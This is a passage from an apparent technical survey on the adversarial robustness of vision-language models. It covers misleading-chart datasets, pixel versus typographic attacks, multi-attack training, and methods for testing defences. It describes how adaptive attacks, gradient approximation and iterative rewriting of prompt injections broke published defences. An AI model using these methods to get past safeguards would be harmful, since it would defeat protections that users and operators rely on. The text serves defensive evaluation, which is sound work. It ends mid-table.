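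*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttackViz, a dataset that applies 11 misleading designs to charts from PlotQA, ChartQA and ChartX. It includes an example only if at least two of three VLMs answer correctly on the original chart and wrongly on the misleading one. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and its accuracy on the PlotQA test charts, misleading and ordinary combined, rose from 41.66% to 52.17%. The next table gives some of the results before and after training, in per cent.

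| Design | PlotQA | ChartQA | ChartX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | 25.75 → 68.86 | 19.36 → 19.08 | 66.67 → 44.44 |
| Inverted axis | 34.17 → 53.85 | 55.90 → 41.03 | 24.81 → 21.80 |
| Marks out of proportion to their labels | 39.86 → 58.36 | 37.09 → 38.74 | 6.12 → 7.35 |
| Ordinary charts | 76.64 → 65.75 | 91.82 → 80.08 | 94.50 → 70.61 |

The gains largely disappeared on charts from other sources. On ChartX, accuracy fell for nine of the ten designs tested. Accuracy on ordinary charts fell everywhere, by 10.9 to 23.9 points. On PlotQA, the trained model did better on charts with truncated axes than on ordinary ones, which suggests it had adapted to the altered charts rather than become better at reading charts in general.

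The same program drew the charts from all three sources, so an unfamiliar drawing style probably isn't the main cause. The data and questions differ between sources, and the model may have learned which answers usually go with PlotQA's questions. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a model this small may overfit more easily than larger ones.

ChartCynics may have transferred better because its model receives enlarged axes and extracted numbers, whatever the chart's source. The two experiments also differ in model size and the use of written reasoning, among other things, so this explanation is uncertain. A defender who mainly wants better answers about charts should start with extraction, since training on misleading charts alone has a large measured downside.

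### Designs the model hasn't trained on

Neither experiment tested whether training protects against a new kind of misleading design. Both used new test charts, some from new sources, but neither held any design out of the training data. The AttackViz results give little reason to expect such protection, since the small model often failed on familiar designs when only the source of the chart changed.

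A separate detector could warn users about misleading charts without answering questions about them. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, provide 57,665 synthetic charts for training such detectors and 2,604 real charts labelled with 12 kinds of misleading design. They found that detection remains very difficult.

AttackViz would suit a test on designs the model hasn't seen, because it labels every chart with the designs applied to it. A researcher could train a model on some of the 11 designs, then test it on the rest and on ordinary charts. The researcher would do best to withhold related designs together. For example, a truncated axis and an axis with an unsuitable range both change how large a difference looks, so a model trained on one would already have learned much of what it needs for the other.

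## How far training against one kind of attack protects against another

Attackers can use attacks that a model wasn't trained against. A model trained on pictures of dogs with faint noise added may get better at recognising dogs in general, and so also resist a card reading "CAT" placed in the picture, or it may learn only to withstand noise. Experiments so far suggest that training on pixel-level changes helps somewhat against other low-level distortions, but gives little protection against attacks that change an image's meaning, and may even make the model more vulnerable to them.

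### Why a pixel budget doesn't cover a label

Pixel training reduces a model's error on image changes that alter each pixel value by at most ε. A semantic attack exceeds this limit, so the training does not guarantee protection against it. The model may still resist the attack, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

A label lies far outside the set. In a greyscale photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 lets each of the 50,176 pixels change by up to 0.0157, or 1.6% of the range. A label of 40 × 20 pixels covers 1.6% of the image, but it can change each pixel it covers by up to 100% of the range.

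| Measure of change | Noise at 4/255 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 50,176 | 800 |
| Total change (ℓ1) | 787 | 800 |
| Square root of the summed squares (ℓ2) | 3.5 | 28.3 |
| Largest change to one pixel (ℓ∞) | 0.0157 | 1 |

The total change is about equal, but the label changes individual pixels by 64 times the per-pixel budget, ε. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem. To cover every possible label, ε would have to be 1, the full range of pixel values, which would also let the attacker replace the whole photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Training the model to answer "dog" to the cat photograph would teach it an error.

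### Distortions that pixel training helps with

Pixel training can still protect against some changes outside its budget. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories, then attacked them with six distortions absent from the training: fog, snow, warping, changes to the data inside a JPEG file, a patterned texture called Gabor noise, and noise with a limit on its total size. For each distortion, an optimiser searched for the version most likely to cause an error.

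Their score compares a classifier with others trained on the very attack in the test:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of this classifier at strength } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy after training on this attack, at strength } k}$$

A classifier that averages 30% where direct training reaches 60% therefore scores 50. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six unfamiliar distortions.

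| Training | Clean accuracy, % | Score, ℓ∞ noise | Mean score, unfamiliar distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 noise, best budget | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both kinds of noise, best budgets | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the mean score for a loss of 2.8 points on clean images, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks seems too harsh. But the classifier was still less than half as accurate as it would have been if trained directly against those attacks. Training with pixel changes increasingly larger than 8/255 made it worse against unfamiliar distortions. Its score on the kind of noise it had trained on was still rising at 16/255, so a defender who tested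 only on that noise would have missed the decline.

None of the six distortions adds evidence for a wrong answer to the picture. Fog and snow make a dog harder to see, but they don't suggest that it is a cat. So the benefit may not extend to attacks that use misleading labels or added objects.

### Labels, difficult photographs and generated scenes

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on images whose difficulty comes from their content rather than from optimised noise. Six of the models were CLIP encoders fine-tuned on pixel attacks, four with FARE and two with TeCoA. The tests included the following images:

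- RTA-100, the 1,000 photographs of objects with wrong names attached that Azuma and Matsui took;
- ImageNet photographs with wrong class names printed on them;
- ImageNet-A, the difficult photographs from Wang and colleagues' tests, which people label correctly about 90% of the time;
- generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day.

To make the animal pictures, Jia and colleagues started with 20 prompts per animal and recombined them over eight generations, looking for prompts whose pictures caused errors.

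The adversarially trained CLIP models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below standard CLIP, although both kinds of model did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet. Standard CLIP did badly on the generated animals, with only 38.25% accuracy. Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on synthetic noise doesn't generalise to natural variation and can make models more vulnerable to it.

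Other experiments indicate roughly how large the loss is. Hufe and colleagues found that an undefended ViT-L encoder scored 54.4% on RTA-100, 23 points above the audit's figure for the adversarially trained models, though the two tests may differ in details. On ImageNet-A, the loss grows with the size of the perturbations allowed in training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, standard CLIP scored 70.8%, while FARE encoders scored 40.6% after training at 2/255 and 23.7% after training at 4/255.

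These results are strong evidence that brief training against pixel changes doesn't protect against changes to an image's meaning, but weaker evidence that it makes models more likely to be misled by a word in the image. FARE and TeCoA encoders are worse at recognising many ordinary objects outside ImageNet, so they might still make some of their RTA-100 errors without the misleading labels. SCAM would allow a cleaner test because every photograph in it has a version with the word hidden. A defender could compare how much accuracy drops when the word is visible for standard CLIP and for FARE4.

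The search that generated the animal pictures used CLIP's own similarity score to keep them close to the intended animal, but CLIP is also one of the models under test. Some of the pictures may therefore not show a recognisable dog. People should label a sample of them before anyone treats 38.25% as a measure of CLIP's mistakes.

The audit mostly tested frozen encoders with small added components for each task, so a complete VLM could behave differently. Its results also may not apply to encoders such as ΔCLIP, which it didn't test and which did better on ImageNet-A than the fine-tuned encoders.

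SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did best overall in the audit. Yet Qwen3-VL, which uses a SigLIP2 encoder, was easy to mislead with noise at 4/255. Resistance to changes of meaning evidently doesn't protect against pixel noise either.

### When noise begins to spell words

The boundary between pixel-level and semantic attacks becomes less clear once a model has trained on noise. Wang and colleagues optimised images to make Δ²LLaVA produce the sentence "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." At a perturbation limit of 16/255, parts of the sentence seemed to appear in the images, although the optimiser had not been set up to draw letters.

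An attacker can make an undefended model produce a target sentence by adding a pattern to the image that means nothing to a person. Training against pixel attacks stops many of these patterns from working, so the most effective attack left may be to write the words in the image. A limit of 16/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 6.3% of its range, which is enough for faint lettering.

An attack can also visibly change an object's shape. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, showed models a football, asked for its shape and optimised the image at 64/255 until the answer was "Cube". The noise that fooled an ordinary LLaVA left the ball round, while the noise that fooled Δ²LLaVA8 turned it into something like a cuboid. Across 12 similar attacks on shape, colour and texture, success took an average of 6.2 optimisation steps against LLaVA and 25.4 against Δ²LLaVA8.

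These observations suggest that pixel training makes models rely more on features that people can also see. This is an improvement, but an attacker who is allowed to make visible changes can simply print a label. The evidence about lettering comes from a few sample images, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often letters appeared. Letters in an image also don't mean that the attack worked, since nearly all the attacks on Δ²LLaVA8 at this budget failed.

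Wang and colleagues suggest that training LLaVA on typographic images might make it even more robust, but they left this for future work. A direct test would be to give Δ²LLaVA8 read-or-ignore training and repeat the attacks at 16/255. If faint lettering is an important part of how the noise works, the attacks should succeed less often or need a larger budget.

### No formula for changes that keep the answer

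In pixel training, a single number defines the permitted changes. A defender against semantic attacks would like a similar measure of distance, one that is small when an edit preserves the right answer and large when it doesn't. Ordinary measures don't do this. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show one photograph in which a goldfinch has been replaced by a pineapple and another with random noise that is hard to notice, and both changes are the same size by the ℓ2 measure.

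They also prove that building a perfect distance measure is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. Such a measure would always place two images with the same correct label closer together than two with different labels. A defender who had one could label any new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled photograph from each category and choosing the label of the nearest, so they wouldn't need to train a classifier.

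Defenders therefore still need a person or another model to check the altered images, and checking can matter even when the alteration is only noise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with noise limited to 8/255 per pixel. From a small human study, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. People scored only about 90% on these attacked images, so a model that agreed perfectly with people would be marked wrong on about one in ten.

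CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so small changes can alter what they show more easily than in a large photograph. The classifier had also been trained on attacks, which tends to make the noise that fools it more meaningful, as with the football. If the ball really looks like a cuboid, "cube" is a reasonable answer. A defender who trains a hardened model on such images with their original labels would teach it to disregard what the images now show.

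### When a model resists too much

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the right answer has changed, such as still answering "dog" after someone repaints a dog in an image as a cat. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples.

A classifier can be too sensitive to noise or miss changes it should detect, and fixing one failure needn't fix the other. A linear classifier multiplies its input by a matrix A. According to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the largest factor by which A can stretch a change determines how sensitive the classifier is to noise, while the directions that A shrinks or removes determine which changes it misses. For example, if A = (1, 0), the output is the first input number and the second has no effect. Changing A to (0.1,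 0) makes the output ten times less sensitive to noise in the first number, but the second still has no effect.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They altered digits to make people read them as different ones, allowing each pixel to change by a large amount, up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the full range. A program made some of the images by moving a digit towards a similar-looking image of a different digit, and one of the researchers drew others by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. With the limit at 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

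One of the models they tested came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. As expected from the proof, it gave the original label to 96% of the program's images. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of these images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but the changes it covers include some that turn one digit into another.

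Ordinary adversarial training had a similar effect. On images changed by up to 0.3 in ways that made people read them differently, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these images. Slightly rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, but models trained against large noise still did worse than the undefended one.

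The danger is probably much smaller at the budgets used for VLMs. A change of 4/255 will rarely alter what a large photograph shows, and 0.4 is about 25 times as large. Training on visible edits is riskier because the permitted changes can easily include ones that matter. LLaVA, for example, lost much of its ability to read after being trained to ignore text. A defender should therefore include some edits that change the answer, labelled with the new answer. For example, if half the training images add a cat's bowl beside the dog, others should replace the dog with a cat.

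### Training against several attacks at once

The obvious remedy for narrow training is to include more kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried both training on only the most harmful available attack for each image and training on all the available attacks.

Resistance to one attack can conflict with resistance to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simplified two-class task in which each input has one strong clue to its class and many very weak ones. Small amounts of noise spread across the weak clues can reverse their combined evidence, while a concentrated change can reverse the strong clue. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the noise but not the concentrated change, and one that relies on the weak clues resists the concentrated change but not the noise. For suitable limits on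 how much each attack can change the input, no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

The noise and label in the calculation above differ in the same way. Both change the image by about 800 in total, but the noise spreads the change over every pixel, while the label concentrates it in a small area. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their task is much simpler than real data. A photograph of a dog has many strong clues, such as ears, fur and a tail, so a model may still recognize the dog when one of them is covered.

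The conflict was milder on real images. For handwritten digits and small photographs, training against several attacks usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each attack separately. A digit classifier trained on three kinds of noise did worse. It seemed robust under attacks that followed its gradients, but only because training had hidden the useful gradients. The weakness remained, and its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that didn't use gradients.

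An attacker can also combine attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found that noise together with a small rotation could cause more errors than either alone, even when the attacker had to divide a fixed budget between them. The equivalent for a VLM would be a photograph that contains both a misleading card and optimised noise. A defender who has trained on both attacks should test them together as well as separately.

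Training against more kinds of attack also takes more computation. Kang and colleagues' joint training used twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the mean score by only 0.2 points. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes poor resistance to unfamiliar attacks as overfitting and proposes covering the different kinds over the course of training, without using all of them at every step. This reduces the computation needed, but the training still covers only attacks that the defender has thought of.

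### Could broader data or better models help?

Image editors could widen the coverage because they can make changes that nobody has written a formula for. The nearest direct evidence comes from image classifiers trained on simple random edits. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, raised Kang and colleagues' mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. The gain in mean score is much smaller than the gain from pixel training, but varied data evidently can help against attacks that it doesn't contain. For VLMs, AOT's generated edits improved scores on ordinary tests, which is only indirect evidence of resistance to attack.

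Mixed training may work better in VLMs than results from older classifiers suggest, because the two defences rely on different parts of the model. Resistance to noise comes mostly from the encoder, while training a model when to read text in an image and when to ignore it works mostly through the language model. A defender could start with a robust encoder, freeze it, and train the language model on images containing misleading words. The encoder would have to preserve text well enough for the language model to read it, which makes ΔCLIP a better choice than FARE4.

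McDonald and colleagues come closest to testing such a combination. They wrote a rude refusal across a photograph of baseball players, then added noise at 16/255 to make the model repeat it. Telling Δ²LLaVA8 to describe only the parts of the image that weren't text made the attack much harder. After 300 steps, the attacker's loss was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The same instruction didn't help an ordinary LLaVA. Pixel training seems to let a model keep following an instruction about text while under attack. However, the comparison used one photograph and two runs, and every run included noise, so it gives little evidence about visible text alone.

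More capable models may also resist some attacks without special training. Westerhoff and colleagues found this for handwritten labels, though a larger language model didn't always help. McDonald and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes up for a weak encoder when images contain pixel noise. They used 200 photographs with noise of up to 16/255, which other researchers had optimised against different models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

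| Model | Clean, direct answer | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE, 2/255 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Δ²LLaVA8 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

The LLaVA models chose from 30 answers and the two larger models from 1,000, so only figures within a row are comparable. Size didn't protect the larger models, and reasoning recovered little of what they had lost, but it helped Δ²LLaVA8 by 11 points. McDonald and colleagues count only the gains of the two adversarially trained models as statistically significant, but they use a strict threshold, so the 6.5-point gain for ordinary LLaVA may also be real.

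They saw the same pattern in a model trained to reason at length, InternVL 3.5 with a 20-billion-parameter language model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning improved its accuracy significantly only after they fine-tuned its encoder on noise.

When a misleading label is added to a photo of a dog, the dog is still visible, so a good language model can detect that the word and the animal disagree. After an attack with optimised noise, the language model works from distorted encoder output. Newer models may therefore need less protection against misleading words than against optimised noise, unless their developers also train the encoder.

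## Testing whether the defence works

However many attacks a defence survives, one new attack can still show that it fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Their developers had tested them against attackers with full access to the model, but new attacks completely broke six and partly broke a seventh. The two that held up both used adversarial training. That is good evidence for adversarial training, but a weak test can make an adversarially trained model look far stronger than it is.

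Testing starts with a claim that someone could disprove, such as "the model answers 60% of these questions correctly when no pixel value changes by more than 4/255 and the attacker knows all its weights". Athalye and colleagues argue that the attacker should at least know the model's design and training method and be able to send it images. They also see no point in limiting the attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because a defence that only slows attacks doesn't make the model more robust.

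### Six tests, in order

1. **Clean performance.** Run the model on unaltered images, including tasks that need fine detail, such as reading. A model that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust on photographs of dogs.
2. **The trained attack.** Use new images, with the same kind of change, budget and number of steps as in training. If the model fails here, the training itself didn't work.
3. **A stronger version of that attack.** Keep the permitted changes the same but search them harder, with more steps, several random starts and more than one reference answer.
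4. **An adaptive attack.** Design an attack for this particular defence after it is finished.
5. **Attack families left out of training.** Choose them before training begins, so that nobody can pick the ones on which the model happens to do well.
6. **Unaltered images that resemble attacks.** Check that the model hasn't become suspicious of ordinary text, notices or charts.

Running the tests in this order saves computation, because a model that fails against the attack it trained on doesn't need to be tested with a 10,000-step attack. The last two tests depend on what the model trained on.

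| Trained attack | Families to leave out | Unaltered images that resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise | Fog, warping, misleading labels | Grainy photographs taken in poor light |
| Printed wrong words | Handwritten notes, a sticker showing a cat | A true label on an object, with a question about what it says |
| Injected instructions in pop-ups | Instructions in emails or chat messages | Genuine sign-in forms and cookie notices |
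| Added distractors | Removed or replaced objects | Naturally crowded scenes |
| Truncated axes | Inverted axes | Ordinary charts of a truly large difference |

Malik and colleagues attacked their tuned LLaVA with two other methods for finding noise and got results consistent with those from APGD. This makes it less likely that the model's robustness depends on a quirk of APGD. But all three methods belong to the same family of attacks, which add small optimised noise, so the results don't show whether the model can resist labels or distractors.

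### How attack strength changes the score

Malik and colleagues ran attacks of different strengths against the same models. The table gives average captioning scores (CIDEr) for LLaVA with four encoders.

| Encoder | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 9.58 | 5.06 | 1.09 |
| FARE4 | 87.56 | 55.00 | 38.98 | 13.03 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.33 | 36.55 | 20.32 | 7.26 |
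| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 81.50 | 64.10 | 41.57 |

With FARE4, LLaVA keeps 45% of its clean score under APGD at 8/255 but only 15% under APGD-Ensemble. Both attacks can change the image by the same amount, but APGD-Ensemble searches more effectively, so the APGD result overstated the model's robustness threefold.

Part of the difference comes from how many reference answers each attack uses. Single APGD makes one human caption, such as "A dog lying on steps", improbable. The model may then write "A brown dog rests on some stairs", which is still right and scores well. APGD-Ensemble prevents this by using several captions.

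Low numerical precision can also stall an attack. At half precision, which single APGD uses throughout, the numbers a computer can store just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a probability of 0.9999 can round to exactly 1. The loss is then zero, and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

A stronger attack can also narrow the gap between two models. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, FARE4 scored 33.9% and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 30.0% under APGD at 8/255. Under APGD-Ensemble, they scored 23.9% and 23.0%, so FARE4's lead fell from 3.9 percentage points to 0.9.

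Weak attacks can also understate a defence's benefit. Adversarial instruction tuning raised average question-answering accuracy by 1.5 points under APGD at 8/255, from 32.5% to 34.0%, but by 4.3 points under the stronger APGD-Ensemble.

When a tester runs several attacks, the score should count the worst result for each image:

$$\text{robust score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in A}\ s\left(a(x_i)\right)$$

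Here A is the set of attacks, a(x_i) is image i after attack a, and s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, out of four images, one attack fools the model on images 1 and 2, and another fools it on images 2 and 3. Accuracy is 50% under each attack. But an attacker can try both and use whichever works, and the model gets only image 4 right under both, so the robust score is 25%.

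### Masked gradients

A model has masked gradients when the gradient that PGD and APGD follow is missing or useless, even though small changes to the image can still fool it. These attacks then fail, and the model looks robust.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 115 and 116 both become 112, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But raising 115 by 6, to 121, changes the rounded value to 128. The defence is therefore still vulnerable within a budget of 8/255, but the zero gradient gives PGD no information about this weakness.

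Athalye and colleagues solved this by running the model normally but leaving out the rounding when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but accurate enough to work over many steps. With such methods, and averaging where the defence was random, they reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of a group of defences that transform the image before the model classifies it.

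Adversarial training doesn't prevent this problem if the training attack is too weak to find the model's real weaknesses. One of the nine defences replaced each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, then trained on attacks designed for that encoding. Its developers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs at about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for ordinary adversarial training without the encoding.

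The developers' own results already showed that accuracy under full access could not have been 80%. Images made against a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access can always use those images too.

### Averaging when the defence is random

Some defences change the image randomly each time, for instance by resizing it. An attack computed for one random version may not work on the next. The attacker therefore looks for noise that works on average:

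$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L\left(t(x)\right)\right]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\left(t_j(x)\right)$$

Here T is the range of random changes, and t₁ to t_k are k samples from it, with new samples drawn at every step. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network.

Another defence resized images to between 299 and 330 pixels and placed them at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its developers tested an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and described an attack over many more as computationally impossible. But an attacker only has to sample the combinations. Athalye and colleagues averaged over such samples and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong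 ten times out of ten.

A test of a random defence must at least use averaging, but that isn't enough to prove the defence works. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this about the random noise they added to images.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack begins when the defence is complete. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. If the defender changes the model after seeing the result, the new version needs a new attack.

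To test an adversarially trained VLM, the attacker should compute gradients through the whole finished model and optimise the noise to change its answer. An attack that targets only the encoder's vectors may repeat the attacks the encoder was trained on. If a detector screens the images, the attacker has to include the detector's score in the loss, so that the same noise evades the detector and changes the answer.

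Researchers still often skip this test for defences that adjust CLIP while it is in use. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its attacks against CLIP without the defence, on the grounds that a realistic attacker may have the public model but not know about the defence. Its results therefore support only the claim that the defence works while it stays secret.

A stronger standard attack can expose weaknesses in a defence even if the attack isn't adaptive. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that an earlier defence of this type, test-time counterattack, remains highly vulnerable to 100-step PGD, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences get sharply worse as attacks strengthen. *ATAC* (2025) provides a better example of how to test a defence. It reports that its defence was exploiting a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, then retests the defence with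 that flaw removed and adds adaptive attacks. The defence kept some of its robustness.

The broadest evidence about fixed tests comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

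Three of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested had trained the model on attack examples. Attacks on one of these, MetaSecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time with a fixed set of injections and 96% of the time with a search that kept the most successful injections and had a language model rewrite them. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed in every case. The researchers conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They say that only training which optimises new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack used in training.

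All these attacks were in text, so the percentages don't apply to images. The lesson about testing still applies, especially to visible changes, where an attacker can also choose freely among wordings and layouts. Read-or-ignore training, for example, used prepared images, and so did its tests, so its high scores still need checking against an attacker who searches for labels that fool the model.

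The search for attacks that beat the defence should include people. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A defender who can't run a competition can at least spend a few hours trying to fool the model by hand.

### What a low success rate can hide

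For their targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues reported both the attack success rate and the quality of the captions that the models produced.

| Model | Success at 4/255, % | CIDEr at 4/255 | Success at 16/255, % | CIDEr at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with TeCoA4 | 0 | 65.2 | 26.7 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE4 | 0 | 80.4 | 65.0 | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 0 | 121.1 | 55.0 | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA4 | 0 | 113.3 | 20.0 | 41.2 |
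| Δ²LLaVA8 | 0 | 107.8 | 3.3 | 37.0 |

At 4/255, only the captions distinguish the five models. At 16/255, attacks succeed less than half as often against LLaVA with TeCoA4 as against ΔLLaVA, but that isn't enough to conclude that it is the better model. Its captions were already poor at 4/255, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its answers tend not to depend on the image.

The success rate also doesn't show when an attack damages the caption without producing the target sentence. At 16/255, Δ²LLaVA8 almost never produced the attacker's sentence, but its caption score was about two thirds lower than at 4/255. In one example at 8/255, the target began "Sell your stocks" and the photograph showed a parked motorcycle. LLaVA with FARE4 described a "Sellwood sign" at the side of the road. This counts as a failed attack, although the attacker's words had evidently influenced the caption.

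A useful report gives the attack success rate and the quality of the answers for the same attacked images, alongside the model's score on clean images. For refusals, the equivalent of the clean score is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. If another model judges the outputs, people should check a sample, because Nasr and colleagues found that automatic judges can be fooled.

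### How much 60 attempts can tell

Δ²LLaVA8's 3.3% is only two successes in 60 attempts. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that would be reasonably compatible with such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 2/60, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 11.4%, so the true rate could be more than three times the observed rate.

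| Result at 16/255 | Successes in 60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Δ²LLaVA8 | 2 | 0.9% to 11.4% |
| Δ²LLaVA4 | 12 | 11.8% to 31.8% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA4 | 16 | 17.1% to 39.0% |

The advantage of Δ²LLaVA8 over the other two is probably real. The difference between Δ²LLaVA4 and TeCoA4 could easily be chance.

A result of zero is also uncertain. At 4/255, all 60 attack attempts on each defended model failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 6.0%. A tester would need at least 381 attempts without a success to bring that upper limit below 1%. Malik and colleagues' targeted tests have much the same limitation, because they used 25 images and three target captions, or 75 attempts per model and budget.

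The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts with the same target sentence are likely to succeed or fail together. Both successes against Δ²LLaVA8 used the same target sentence, beginning "A person suffers", which succeeded in two of ten cases. It is the only target that starts like an ordinary caption, which may make it easier to produce. An attacker can choose such sentences, so a test needs many targets as well as many images, and should report the result for the worst target alongside the average.

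### The clean-data control

A model may improve after adversarial training only because it has had more training. To control for this, the defender trains a second model from the same starting point, with the same questions and number of updates, but on unaltered versions of the same images. The difference in performance between the two models is the effect of the alterations.

Suppose accuracy under attack is 30% before training, 45% after adversarial training and 38% after training on clean images as a control. The altered images then contributed only 7 of the 15 points gained. For AOT, which trains on edited scenes, the control training produced most of the gain on one of its main tests.

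Malik and colleagues' comparison comes close to this design. Both of their models use AdvXLCLIP-L and go through the same two training stages, but only one is trained on attacked images in the second stage. The attacked images therefore probably caused that model's gains.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of ΔLLaVA with Δ²LLaVA isolates the effect of adversarial images less well, because they also let the encoder change during adversarial tuning. A better control would be a model tuned on clean images with the same slowly changing encoder.

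Defenders also have to decide whether to match the clean and adversarially trained models by number of updates or by computation. Matching updates measures the effect of the attacks. With three PGD steps, equal computation would let the clean model train on about four times as many images, so that comparison shows whether more ordinary data would have helped more.

Another control can be a model trained on images with harmless alterations, such as random noise of the same size, or correct or irrelevant words in place of misleading ones. If this model resists attacks as well as the adversarially trained one, the improvement came from more varied training images rather than from the search for damaging ones. Researchers should train each version several times, because scores from two runs of the same method can differ by a point or more.

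### Testing against visible changes

As with training images, people have to check that an added object or a redrawn chart hasn't changed the right answer. The tester then drops any image where these people's answers differ from the stored answer, and reports the number dropped.

Suppose a model gives the stored answer for 150 of 200 edited photographs, an accuracy of 75%. Human reviewers then find that 20 of the edits changed the correct answer, so those images are excluded. If the model was marked wrong on all 20, its accuracy on the remaining images is 150 out of 180, or 83%. If it was marked right on all 20, its accuracy is 130 out of 180, or 72%.

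The attacker should also be trained against the final model, because training has already dealt with the edits that fooled earlier versions. The control model trained on clean data needs its own attacker, trained for just as long, or the comparison will favour one of the models.

Testers can search for effective printed labels without using gradients. They can start with 50 labels that vary in wording, font and position, and record how probable the right answer is with each. They then keep the ten labels that lower this probability most and make variations of them for the next round. Zhang and colleagues tested web-agent defences in a similar way, rewriting each notice after it failed. Testers should report the number of attempts, because success rates after one attempt and after a hundred aren't comparable.

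### Signs of failure

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, which make up the first five rows of this table. The other rows cover problems with the model, the data or the scoring.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
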